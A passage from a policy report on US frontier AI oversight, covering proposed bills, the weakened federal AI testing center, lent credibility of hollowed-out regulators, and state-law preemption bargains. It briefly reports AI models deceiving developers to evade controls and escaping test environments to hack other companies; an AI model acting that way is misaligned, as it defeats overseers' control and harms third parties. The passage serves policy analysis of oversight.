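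Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which did not mention the center. It would give most of the same duties to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the under secretary would write the rules, license the auditors and receive companies' reports of safety incidents. Those incidents would include theft of a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls.

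The new office existed only in the bill, which provided little for it. The bill created the post of under secretary in its list of definitions. It authorised no money for the office and gave it no special power to hire experts, though the June draft had offered the center both. The commerce secretary would have appointed the under secretary alone, whereas the department's other under secretaries need the president's nomination and the Senate's approval. The under secretary would have had 180 days to produce three sets of rules, covering developers' safety plans, the auditors, and which changes to a model are large enough to require new disclosures.

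The switch looks like a judgement on the center, which by late July could not freely publish and was losing its director. Obernolte may also have seen no need to include the center in a second bill, because he was already trying to establish it in law through the AI Security and Innovation Act. That bill's amended text (House Science Committee, 2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days to set up the center. If Congress had passed both bills, NIST would have had a testing office and Commerce a separate rule-making office, with nothing in the FRONTIER Act to connect them.

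By early December, there were three more ambitious proposals. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. They differ in how much they would use the center and who would do the testing.

| Proposal | Stage in early December 2026 | Government body | Who would test or audit models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Approved by a House committee in June | The center, with a statute but no power to compel | The center, if companies agree |
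| FRONTIER Act, July version | Since revised | A new under secretary | Licensed private organisations |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed by Trahan | A new regulator in Commerce | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | A new regulator in Commerce | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | CAISI, with new powers, and the commerce secretary | Government evaluators inside the companies |

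The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three December proposals, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte was still talking to Trahan about it but had not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter, because a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, although the government would rely on independent organisations to check it.

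Under either bill, the government would not need many scientists to run its own tests, but somebody would have to judge whether the private auditors were competent. The center's staff have more practice at evaluating frontier models than almost anyone else in the federal government, so a new regulator might well borrow or hire them. The center could therefore help a successor even if Congress gave the center no role, as long as its staff were still there when the successor opened.

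The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would come closest to reviving the center. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own employees, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. The center could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that the center could use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

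These powers would go far beyond those of the institute Biden's officials created, and would also cover loss of control, the danger missing from Lutnick's list of examples. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs justified the bill partly by pointing to models that had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies. Beyer also cited recent incidents. Like the House members who investigated Superfund, these sponsors used specific failures to argue for a stronger law.

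But the draft gives only limited support to the idea that having an existing body makes revival fast. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later, in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill on the first day of its new session in January 2027. Part of any such delay would be spent writing rules and giving companies time to comply, which takes about as long for an old regulator as for a new one. An existing center saves time mainly on recruiting people and learning how to test.

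The choice of body also matters less to legislators than it might seem. The July bill created an under secretary with a single definition, and the December bills show that members of Congress can propose a new regulator as easily as expand an old one. The center's survival gives them another option but does not determine which they choose. No one can know whether Beyer's group would have proposed equally strong powers for a new agency if Lutnick had closed the institute in 2025, but the other two bills suggest they could have.

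The SAFE AI draft would leave a revived center in the department whose secretary carried out its conversion. A secretary who disliked the center's new powers could fill it with compliant staff or leave posts empty, as happened at EPA and the CFPB even though both had strong statutes. Congress responded at EPA in 1984 by making the agency's inaction hurt industry too. A similar clause for AI could keep a new frontier model off the market until the center had finished testing it. Companies would then have a reason to lobby for a well-staffed center, but also for a quick and lenient one.

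## How can a body lend credibility to policies it does not scrutinize?

People may keep trusting a weakened agency even if no scandal or election has yet revived it. Lent credibility is the trust a policy or product gains when a body known for safety work appears to support it. If the body has stopped checking, people may be less careful than if it didn't exist. An American privacy board and an American savings-bank regulator have both lent credibility to things they were not scrutinizing. The US center could do the same, but there is little evidence that it does now.

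### Symbolic reassurance

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, the political scientist Murray Edelman (1960) asked why people stayed quiet when American laws that promised to protect them by restraining companies often failed to do so. Other scholars attributed this to apathy. Edelman replied that nobody can observe apathy, because it is a state of mind, whereas anyone can see that a group has stopped protesting. A group may go quiet because it does not care, because it thinks protest is futile, or because the policy has given it what it wanted.

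Edelman then distinguished people who want resources from a policy, meaning goods or the freedom to act, from people who want a symbol that somebody has a threat under control. Small, well-organised groups, such as the regulated companies, follow the details of a law and secure the resources. The large, unorganised public hears that a law has passed or an agency has opened, and feels safer. Edelman called this symbolic reassurance, and the argument became the second chapter of his book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964).

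Edelman's agencies could reassure people without a distinguished past, since a new statute could do so before anyone had enforced it. A converted safety body can also draw on its past work, and it can give false assurance if it earned a good reputation but its scrutiny has since declined without outsiders noticing. Someone defending a product or policy can then point to the body, or let people assume it has checked, and the audience demands less protection than it would have if the body had closed.

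It is easy to accuse a body of false assurance, and the accusation is hard to disprove early on. Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010) used Edelman's phrase against Elizabeth Warren, who was then setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau's later case against Wells Fargo was more than symbolic. Anyone making the accusation needs to show that the body does not scrutinize the policies and that somebody relies on it to do so.

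### A worked example

Suppose people think a new product has a 50% chance of being safe. A genuine reviewer approves 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 products, half of them safe, it approves 45 safe ones and 10 unsafe ones. Since 45 of its 55 approvals go to safe products, its approval should raise people's estimate to about 82%. Approval from a reviewer that approves everything gives no information, so it should leave the estimate at 50%.

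Now suppose the reviewer has quietly started to approve everything, while its audience is still 80% sure that it is genuine. The audience expects it to approve a safe product with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92, and an unsafe one with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. By Bayes' rule, an approval raises the audience's belief that the product is safe from 0.5 to 0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 0.36), or about 0.72. This gain of 0.22 is unearned, because the reviewer would have approved the product whether or not it was safe.

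| Audience's confidence that the reviewer is genuine | Belief that an approved product is safe | Unearned part if the reviewer approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0 |

An audience can be unsure whether a reviewer is genuine without being misled. If it is 80% sure, and four out of five such reviewers are genuine, then about 72% of the products they approve will be safe and the audience's belief is correct on average. False assurance arises when the 80% is out of date. The audience can also make the opposite error. If it is only 80% sure of a reviewer who is genuine, it gives that reviewer's approvals 0.10 less weight than they deserve.

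The unearned trust matters only if it changes what somebody does. A buyer who must be at least 60% confident in a product before using it would refuse it without a reviewer but accept it after an empty approval. Closing the reviewer would protect that buyer. Someone who would have used the product anyway, or who requires 80% confidence, acts the same way in both cases. The case for abolition therefore depends on how many important decisions require a level of confidence between what people would have without a reviewer and what they have after an empty approval.

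After five approvals in a row, an attentive audience's confidence in the reviewer should also fall from 80% to about 17%, and a sixth approval would raise its belief that a product is safe to only 53%. Confidence falls faster if an approved product turns out to be unsafe. A single such case lowers it from 80% to 44%, because a genuine reviewer lets through only a fifth of unsafe products, while an empty one lets through all of them.

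In this example an empty reviewer never rejects anything, so a single rejection would convince the audience that the reviewer is genuine. Real bodies can be strict with some products and lenient with others, and their strictness in one area may protect their reputation in the other.

### Europe's data deal and the privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent American agency that reviews counter-terrorism programs. It earned its reputation in 2014 by finding that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no sound legal basis. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member on a board that needs three to make formal decisions.

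The European Commission was relying on the board at the time. EU law allows personal data to flow freely to a country whose protections are "essentially equivalent" to Europe's. The Commission had decided in July 2023 that the United States met this test for companies that join the Data Privacy Framework. The EU's top court had struck down two earlier arrangements. *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (Allioui, 2025) explains that the board has a part in appointing the judges of the Data Protection Review Court, which the United States created to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance. eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* lists the board among several layers of oversight, along with inspectors general and congressional committees.

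Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. The court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It thought the rules on appointing and dismissing the American judges protected their independence well enough, even though those rules do not come from an act of Congress. It also accepted that American agencies may collect data in bulk without prior approval from an independent authority, as long as judges can review the collection afterwards.

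The court's conclusions apply to the United States as it was in July 2023. According to *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), the ruling confirms that American protection was adequate "on the date of adoption of the contested decision". Trump emptied the board 18 months after that date, so the removals did not affect the ruling. Allioui points out that the higher court, the Court of Justice, has previously taken later circumstances into account.

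Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists four grounds, which concern the judges' independence, the legal basis of their court, bulk collection without prior approval, and the president's power to secretly change the permitted aims of that collection. None concerns the board's lost members. The appeal was still pending in November 2026, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026).

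Part of this history fits the mechanism well. The board had earned its standing, its scrutiny collapsed, and a decision that cited the board as a safeguard stayed in force. But the audience knew about the collapse, and Members of the European Parliament debated the removals. In noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers*, the campaigner Max Schrems, whose lawsuits brought down both earlier arrangements, called Latombe's case "a rather narrow challenge" and said a broader review should end differently. His group also complained that the court was out of date on American law.

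The assurance survived because it was written into a legal decision, and the people who could reopen that decision had good reason not to. Allioui notes that the Commission could suspend or repeal it. Doing so in October 2025 would have disrupted more than 2,800 certified American companies, and by November 2026 the Commerce Department counted more than 3,700 participants. In a case like this, an informed public offers less protection than the worked example suggests, because the rules can require people to accept a reviewer's approval even when everyone knows the reviewer is empty.

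Abolishing the board, however, might not have changed anything. By July 2026 the US Supreme Court had upheld Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces companies' promises under the framework. The European Data Protection Board asked the Commission to review its decision, which describes FTC commissioners as removable only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Duball reports that American and European officials remained confident in the framework that November, although the Commission was still assessing the ruling. If a Supreme Court ruling did not make the Commission withdraw its decision, closing one advisory board might not have done so either.

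### AIG and its chosen supervisor

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency that regulated savings banks, became responsible for the insurance group AIG because AIG opened a savings bank in 2000. Years later that bank had about $1.1 billion in assets, whereas AIG as a whole had held about $1 trillion at the end of 2007.

An EU directive required foreign financial groups operating in Europe to have a home-country supervisor for the whole group. *September 2008*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report, describes how the OTS tried to persuade the Europeans that it could do this for AIG, promising "continuous on-site reviews of AIG and its subsidiaries". Finn (2010), an OTS regional director, testified in *Statement of Michael E. Finn* that the agency learned in January 2007 that Europe had accepted its supervision as equivalent. He stressed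 that this status gave the OTS no new powers.

The danger was in a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. It had sold credit default swaps, contracts that worked much like insurance against losses on debt, and much of that debt was risky American mortgages. The OTS did a limited review of these contracts in July 2007 and concluded that the risk was too small to measure. A week later, Goldman Sachs first demanded collateral on them. The OTS put off a fuller review, citing a lack of time and staff, and began it only in September 2008, ten days before AIG asked the Federal Reserve for a rescue.

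The agency had meanwhile reassured the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, telling it in August 2008 that it was "generally comfortable" with AIG's access to cash. On 16 September the New York Fed lent AIG $85 billion. John Reich, a former OTS director, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had "no clue" that month how much AIG owed on the swaps. He compared an agency like his trying to supervise all of AIG to "a gnat on an elephant".

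The OTS gained Europe's trust through its official status and its promises, not through an earned reputation. It had never been able to supervise a group like AIG. Companies that can choose their supervisor may prefer a weak one, and those the OTS supervised may have liked its limits. Fortune's *Fed takes a flogging in FCIC report* (2011) describes an internal Federal Reserve study from January 2008 on why none of the investment banks had chosen the Fed to supervise their whole group. The main reason was that the Fed's supervision was more comprehensive than the alternatives, including the OTS. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that AIG had selected "a weak federal regulator".

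It is harder to judge how much harm Europe's misplaced trust did. Without an acceptable American supervisor, European authorities could have supervised the group themselves or required it to set up a European holding company. But AIG Financial Products had stopped selling most of these swaps in December 2005, more than a year before Europe accepted the OTS, and it already had $80 billion of obligations by then. A better supervisor in 2007 could have pressed AIG to insure itself against losses or hold more cash, but could not have prevented the sales.

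The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission mainly blamed AIG's own risk management and the deregulation that kept state insurance supervisors away from the swaps. Finn also defended the OTS on the grounds that the law required it to protect the savings bank and that other regulators covered about 85% of AIG's capital. The OTS also criticised AIG increasingly and lowered its rating in March 2008. The Commission was unsympathetic to the argument about legal limits because the OTS had asked for the wider responsibility in Europe.

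The case is good evidence that an official supervisor can reassure other governments about risks it has not examined, but weaker evidence that removing the supervisor would have prevented the damage.

### What has anyone claimed on the strength of the center's tests?

Even the closest public statements about the US center do not present its tests as proof that an American model is safe. Kevin Hassett used the phrase "proven safe" in May 2026, but he was describing a possible future system. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's boast that "American AI dominates" did rest on the center's tests, but those only compared American models with DeepSeek's, and a model can be much safer than a bad competitor and still be dangerous.

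The accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025 described specific flaws, which gives a customer more information than a general claim of government approval. Companies may make stronger claims in private sales meetings or in lobbying, where outsiders would not hear them. Misplaced trust is also likely in federal purchasing, since the center has agreed to help the General Services Administration test AI products that agencies buy. An official choosing a product might treat that involvement as a guarantee without asking what the center had tested.

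### Silence, a new name and bad press

The center does not issue approvals, so it has less credibility to lend than the reviewer in the worked example. But silence can work like an approval if people expect a body to speak when it finds something wrong. Suppose the center objects to the same products that the genuine reviewer would reject. If every objection became public, hearing none would raise belief in a product's safety from 0.5 to 0.82. If officials kept every objection secret, hearing none should leave that belief at 0.5. If half of the objections became public, it should rise to 0.61.

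After the June pause on public reports, the center's staff could still test models and warn officials. But the public can now learn almost nothing from the center's silence about a new American model, and people who don't know about the restriction may take that silence as good news. ABC News carried a comparison with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. AI customers have no comparable reports from the center on American models.

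The center's published criticism of Chinese models complicates this because it can restore the center's credibility, just as one rejection restores all of a reviewer's reputation in the worked example. A reader of the tough July report on Kimi K3 could reasonably conclude that the center is competent and willing to deliver bad news. It is competent, but it is willing to deliver bad news only about foreign models. A reader who also expects it to criticize American models will be too reassured when it publishes no criticism of them.

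Dropping the word "safety" from the center's name should reduce the credibility it can lend, because a stranger would not guess from "Advancing Innovation and Standards" that the office looks for dangers. But journalists still use the word. In November 2026, 17 months after the government dropped it, ABC News called the office "the US center for AI safety" in its headline for an Associated Press story. The line below the headline mentioned the missing leader and the end of publication, so readers were reminded of the center's old reputation as they learned the bad news.

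That kind of coverage is the best reason to doubt that the center now lends much credibility. Newspapers and television have reported its troubles, and members of Congress from both parties have written to complain. OpenAI, which could benefit from a government tester's reputation, called in June for the center to be strengthened. Most people who follow AI policy therefore know it is weak. Most other people have probably never heard of it, so it has no reputation among them that could make a policy more credible.

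The people most likely to be misled know that the center exists but have not kept up with what happened to it. State legislators, foreign officials and purchasing managers could all be in this position. There may not be many of them, but some make decisions that affect millions of people.

### Where false assurance could grow

The privacy board's history suggests that formal reliance is more dangerous than public ignorance. Washington's arrangements for AI have so far been vague. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies to join a voluntary safety pact based on what he called "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reports that the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies. If it named the center as the monitor without giving it staff or a right to publish, the center's position would be much like that of the OTS with AIG.

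The White House also has a framework for evaluating frontier models but is not releasing it publicly, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders would find it hard to assess a claim that a model had passed, because they could not see what passing required. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify.

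Closing the center would not solve this problem. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency now share the testing work, and all are older and better known than the center. A politician who wanted to reassure the public could cite any of them as soon as the center closed, so closing it might not leave the visible gap that the argument for abolition depends on. The other agencies' tests may be good, but outsiders would be no better able to check them.

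An easier way to reduce unearned trust would be for the center to publish a short notice about each American model it tests. The notice could state how long the test lasted, what access the company gave, which dangers the staff did not examine and whether the company fixed the problems they found, while leaving out anything useful to an attacker. This would help people judge how genuine the review had been. The White House would have to allow it, and an administration that wanted to use the center for reassurance might refuse.

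The risk would increase if the center regained its reputation before its independence. The AI Security and Innovation Act, for example, would establish the center in law and give it more money, but leave its tests voluntary and its director answerable to the commerce secretary. The legal status and money would probably improve the center's work, but they would also make its name more useful to anyone arguing that the federal government already has AI under control, including those who want federal law to override stricter state rules.

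## Can a weak federal body be used to head off stronger rules?

A company can use a weak testing body to head off stronger rules by offering to cooperate with it in exchange for relief from binding law, and a legislator who knows exactly how weak the body is may still accept. OpenAI proposed three such exchanges involving the US center between March 2025 and June 2026, and members of Congress drafted a fourth. The laws at stake were state laws, because Congress has passed no binding safety rules for frontier models. None of the four exchanges has gone through. Closing the center would have made them somewhat harder to propose, but supporters of preemption (using federal law to override state law) have also pursued it without involving the center.

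### OpenAI's first two offers

OpenAI preferred federal rules to state rules well before the conversion. In an August 2024 letter, the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models, while supporting federal regulation in general terms (OpenAI, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

OpenAI made its first explicit offer on 13 March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, proposed that AI companies voluntarily share models and knowledge with the federal government in exchange for exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) described the bargain similarly. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute".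 Lehane conceded in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

OpenAI's reimagined institute would be the companies' single "front door" to the government. It would check foreign models for backdoors and malign influence, coordinate technical standards, and give companies classified intelligence about threats. Less than three months later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave the converted center a similar list of tasks. He may not have taken them from OpenAI, since worry about Chinese models was widespread in Washington by then and the White House had received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. Either way, OpenAI got much of the institution it had described, though not preemption, which Lutnick had no power to grant.

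The public would have gained little from this exchange. OpenAI had promised the institute access in August 2024 without any such relief, so the government would have been granting legal protection in return for access it already had. Participation would also have stayed "purely voluntary". Unless Congress set minimum terms, a company could have joined for the legal protection and then shared very little.

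OpenAI next turned to California, which could give companies relief without waiting for Congress. On 11 August 2025, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) suggested to Newsom that the state treat some developers as already complying with its rules. A developer would qualify by signing the European Union's Code of Practice for AI or by making a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency such as the center. OpenAI had said a week earlier that it would sign the code.

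These two routes required very different things of a company. By OpenAI's own account, the European code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. An agreement with the center committed a company to tests of abilities that affect national security, but the center could not act on the results. Under Lehane's wording of the proposal, signing such an agreement would have been enough, whatever the tests found.

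Lehane's best argument was that federal testers can use classified information and expertise that no state has. This is true, but California was mainly asking companies to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, and a state can require that without doing its own testing. A federal test cannot replace those duties, because the public learns nothing from it unless somebody publishes the results.

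Lehane did not exaggerate the center's work, so Newsom could judge the offer on accurate information. Seven weeks later, Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI law. It lets the state accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own only if they are about as strict or stricter, a condition that an agreement to be tested does not meet.

### OpenAI's 2026 blueprint

By June 2026 OpenAI was offering much more. New York had passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, was waiting for the governor's signature. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed copying the main requirements of all three into federal law, which the company called "reverse federalism". Developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents, protect unreleased models from theft and hire an outside auditor every year. Once the framework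 was in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

The center would become permanent and get more money, faster hiring and a director who reported to a cabinet member. Once it had enough expertise and staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models for testing before release. They would then publish the findings and explain how they had responded. The center could recommend changes but could not block a release. If the center missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

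These terms would improve on the present arrangement, in which companies can refuse a test and the public learns almost nothing about American models. They also put OpenAI at odds with the White House, which had just given the National Security Agency the job that OpenAI wanted a civilian body to do (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026).

The most useful criticism is that preemption is quick to enact but the rest of the plan is slow to build. Khan (2026) makes it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. The center would have to work out the methods, partly with the companies it was measuring. If Congress overrode the states first, working state laws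 would disappear before anything could replace them. OpenAI's phrase "in place" leaves open whether preemption would start when Congress passed the framework or only once the center could carry it out.

Khan also warns that the required test would bind companies only as far as the center had the capacity to finish it. The events of 2026 make this a serious weakness. A president who disliked the tests could cut the center's staff instead of repealing them. The center would then miss its deadlines, and companies could legally release their models. Congress did the opposite with hazardous waste in 1984, when it made industry suffer if the Environmental Protection Agency was late.

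Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a stronger system, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, two days after the blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would write the center into law, let it collect fees, and authorise $100 million a year for it for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, ten times the amount set aside for it in 2026. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the center within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

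The center would also license private auditors, called independent verification organizations. Every developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire one. The auditor would check whether the developer was following its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. Breaking the rules could cost a company $1 million a day.

In return, for three years states could not pass or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI and how companies deploy it, and apply laws that are not specific to AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Trahan's office listed the laws the draft would preempt, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would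 be "federalized", which in the draft meant preempted. State attorneys general would keep a role in enforcement.

Most of those three laws' requirements would have survived in federal form. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft followed them closely but was stricter in some places and weaker in others. The draft would have counted some incidents that had not yet caused harm, and it included a licensing system for auditors, which none of the states had. But it left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, though the sponsors' next bill added them. New York and Illinois also required reports within 72 hours and set penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

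The states' real loss would have been the freedom to respond to new dangers for three years. The federal side of the bargain was also less certain than the state side. Congress would still have had to appropriate the $100 million. Developers would have had up to a year to hire an auditor, so a third of the three years could have passed before the first audit, even if the center licensed auditors in time. The center's legal powers would also have expired after three years, so unless Congress acted by then, the country would have lost them when the states regained their freedom.

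| Proposal | Offered in return for relief | State rules at stake | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to the White House, March 2025 | Voluntary cooperation with a reimagined institute | Rules on frontier model security, for companies taking part | The institute was converted, without preemption |
| OpenAI to California, August 2025 | An agreement with the center, or signing the European code | California's requirements, for companies that signed | Newsom signed SB 53 |
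| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Required tests, audits and incident reports | Laws on the same frontier safety risks | No federal law |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Audits, incident reports, fines and a larger center | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | The sponsors introduced a narrower bill |

### Why many Democrats refused

Trahan and two other Democrats supported the draft, but the House Democrats' commission on AI rejected it the day it came out. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) quotes the commission as saying that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The commission added that many of the groups it consulted did not think the draft could even serve as a basis for discussion. The AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation all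 opposed preemption.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the current minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum. He argued that states had protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. The head of another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophe and loss of control but thought it gave too little in exchange for what it took from the states.

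Democrats also had a reason to wait, since they could hope for better terms if they won the House that November. Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent, but he was preparing a plan for the party to use if it won. The draft also faced problems among Republicans. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise supported preemption but said he would look to Brett Guthrie, the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies.

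The Democrats who refused the exchange thought preemption was too much to concede, even for a much larger center. Because the draft tied the center's growth to preemption, people who wanted better federal testing opposed the bill that would have paid for it. The center was worse off as a result. Two weeks later Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would leave state safety laws in place but authorise only $20 million a year.

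Safety groups kept to that position. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. They wanted states to remain free to go further, and they warned against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Their letter did not mention the center.

### Do voluntary measures reduce demand for law?

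Politicians can turn down an explicit bargain, but a weak body might also reduce demand for stronger rules without anyone proposing a trade, because people think somebody is already dealing with the problem. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested a similar idea in environmental politics by running experiments on how voters, activists and government officials reacted when companies volunteered to limit their environmental damage. They reached the activists with help from Audubon, a bird conservation society.

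Fairly modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. The result for officials matters most here because they are the most likely to know that a voluntary program is weaker than a law.

A weak body can head off stronger rules even if everyone reasons correctly. Suppose a strict law would prevent 60 units of harm, and campaigning for it is worth the trouble only if it prevents at least 50. A voluntary program that prevents 15 leaves only 45 for the law to prevent, so the campaign stops. The companies have then avoided the law by preventing a quarter of the harm it would have prevented. The center could have the same effect when its tests help, as they did when its staff found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

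Voluntary action by companies could lower support for legislation, but it could also raise it, for example by showing that a stricter standard is affordable. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) sets out both possibilities. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023), a later study of whether companies' social and environmental programs reduce that support, described research on the question as still a "small but growing" field. Findings about pollution are therefore a reason to take the risk seriously, but they can't show how large it is for AI.

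The center partly resembles the voluntary programs. Companies choose whether to take part, and five of the leading American developers do, which is close to the industry-wide participation that had the strongest effect. But companies that sign with the center promise only to let others examine their systems, not to do less damage, as companies in environmental programs do. People who understand this difference should find the center less reassuring. However, because it is a government office, some people may think that regulation already exists.

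A testing body can also increase demand for legislation by publishing unfavorable findings, such as those on Kimi K3 that Representative Khanna raised with the Commerce Department. A voluntary pollution program run by the polluters would rarely give its critics such evidence. The center now publishes unfavorable findings only about Chinese models, so the restrictions of 2026 have probably made it more like the programs in the experiments.

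### Would closing the center have helped?

The record so far is the best reply to the worry that a weak federal body will take the place of stronger rules. In July 2025, a month after the conversion, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. Both states acted even though a federal testing body existed, and California did so even though OpenAI had offered cooperation with that body as an alternative. The main federal bills of December 2026 would all leave stronger state laws in force. They include a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act, so even Trahan, the draft's main Democratic sponsor, has moved away from the draft's bargain.

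This does not prove that the center had no effect. Without federal testers, state legislators might have passed tougher laws, or passed them sooner. Preemption could also return in the final negotiations over any federal law. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but they will need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and leading Republicans want to preempt state rules.

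If Lutnick had closed the institute in 2025, OpenAI's letter to California could have offered only one of its two routes to compliance, the European code. The March 2025 offer would still have been possible, since it needed only some office in the Commerce Department. OpenAI's blueprint would have changed more, because it depended on a federal tester that already had staff and agreements with companies.

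Efforts to preempt state rules did not depend on the center. The 2025 ban offered no federal safety rules in exchange, and Google asked that year for federal policy to override state rules on frontier models. The clearest case is the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from their June draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulation. It would do this without the center, assigning the center's duties to a new under secretary.

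A better argument for closure is that preemption failed 99 to 1 when it offered nothing in return, but a year later a draft with a federal body, audits and fines attracted three Democratic sponsors. A federal body probably does make preemption easier to defend. But the audits and fines must have mattered too, and the sponsors could have assigned them to another office.

A stronger center would also be more useful in a bargain than the present one, because legislators have more reason to give up state laws for a federal body that works. A restored safety institute would therefore carry the same risk, though losing state laws may be acceptable if the federal rules are good enough. Congress could limit the risk by making federal rules a minimum that states may exceed, or by delaying any preemption until the center has shown that it can finish its evaluations on time. Closing the center would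 remove one thing that could be offered in exchange for state laws, but it would also leave Congress with less to build on if it wanted federal rules strong enough to justify giving up those laws.

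## What happens after a body is abolished?

American governments close agencies fairly often, but they usually give the work and many of the staff to another agency. They can replace an agency quickly after an accident or a scandal, though the replacement tends to keep its predecessor's habits. The closest match to closing the US center came in January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed a board that investigated serious cyber-attacks. Members of Congress were still proposing a successor in November 2026.

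### How often agencies end

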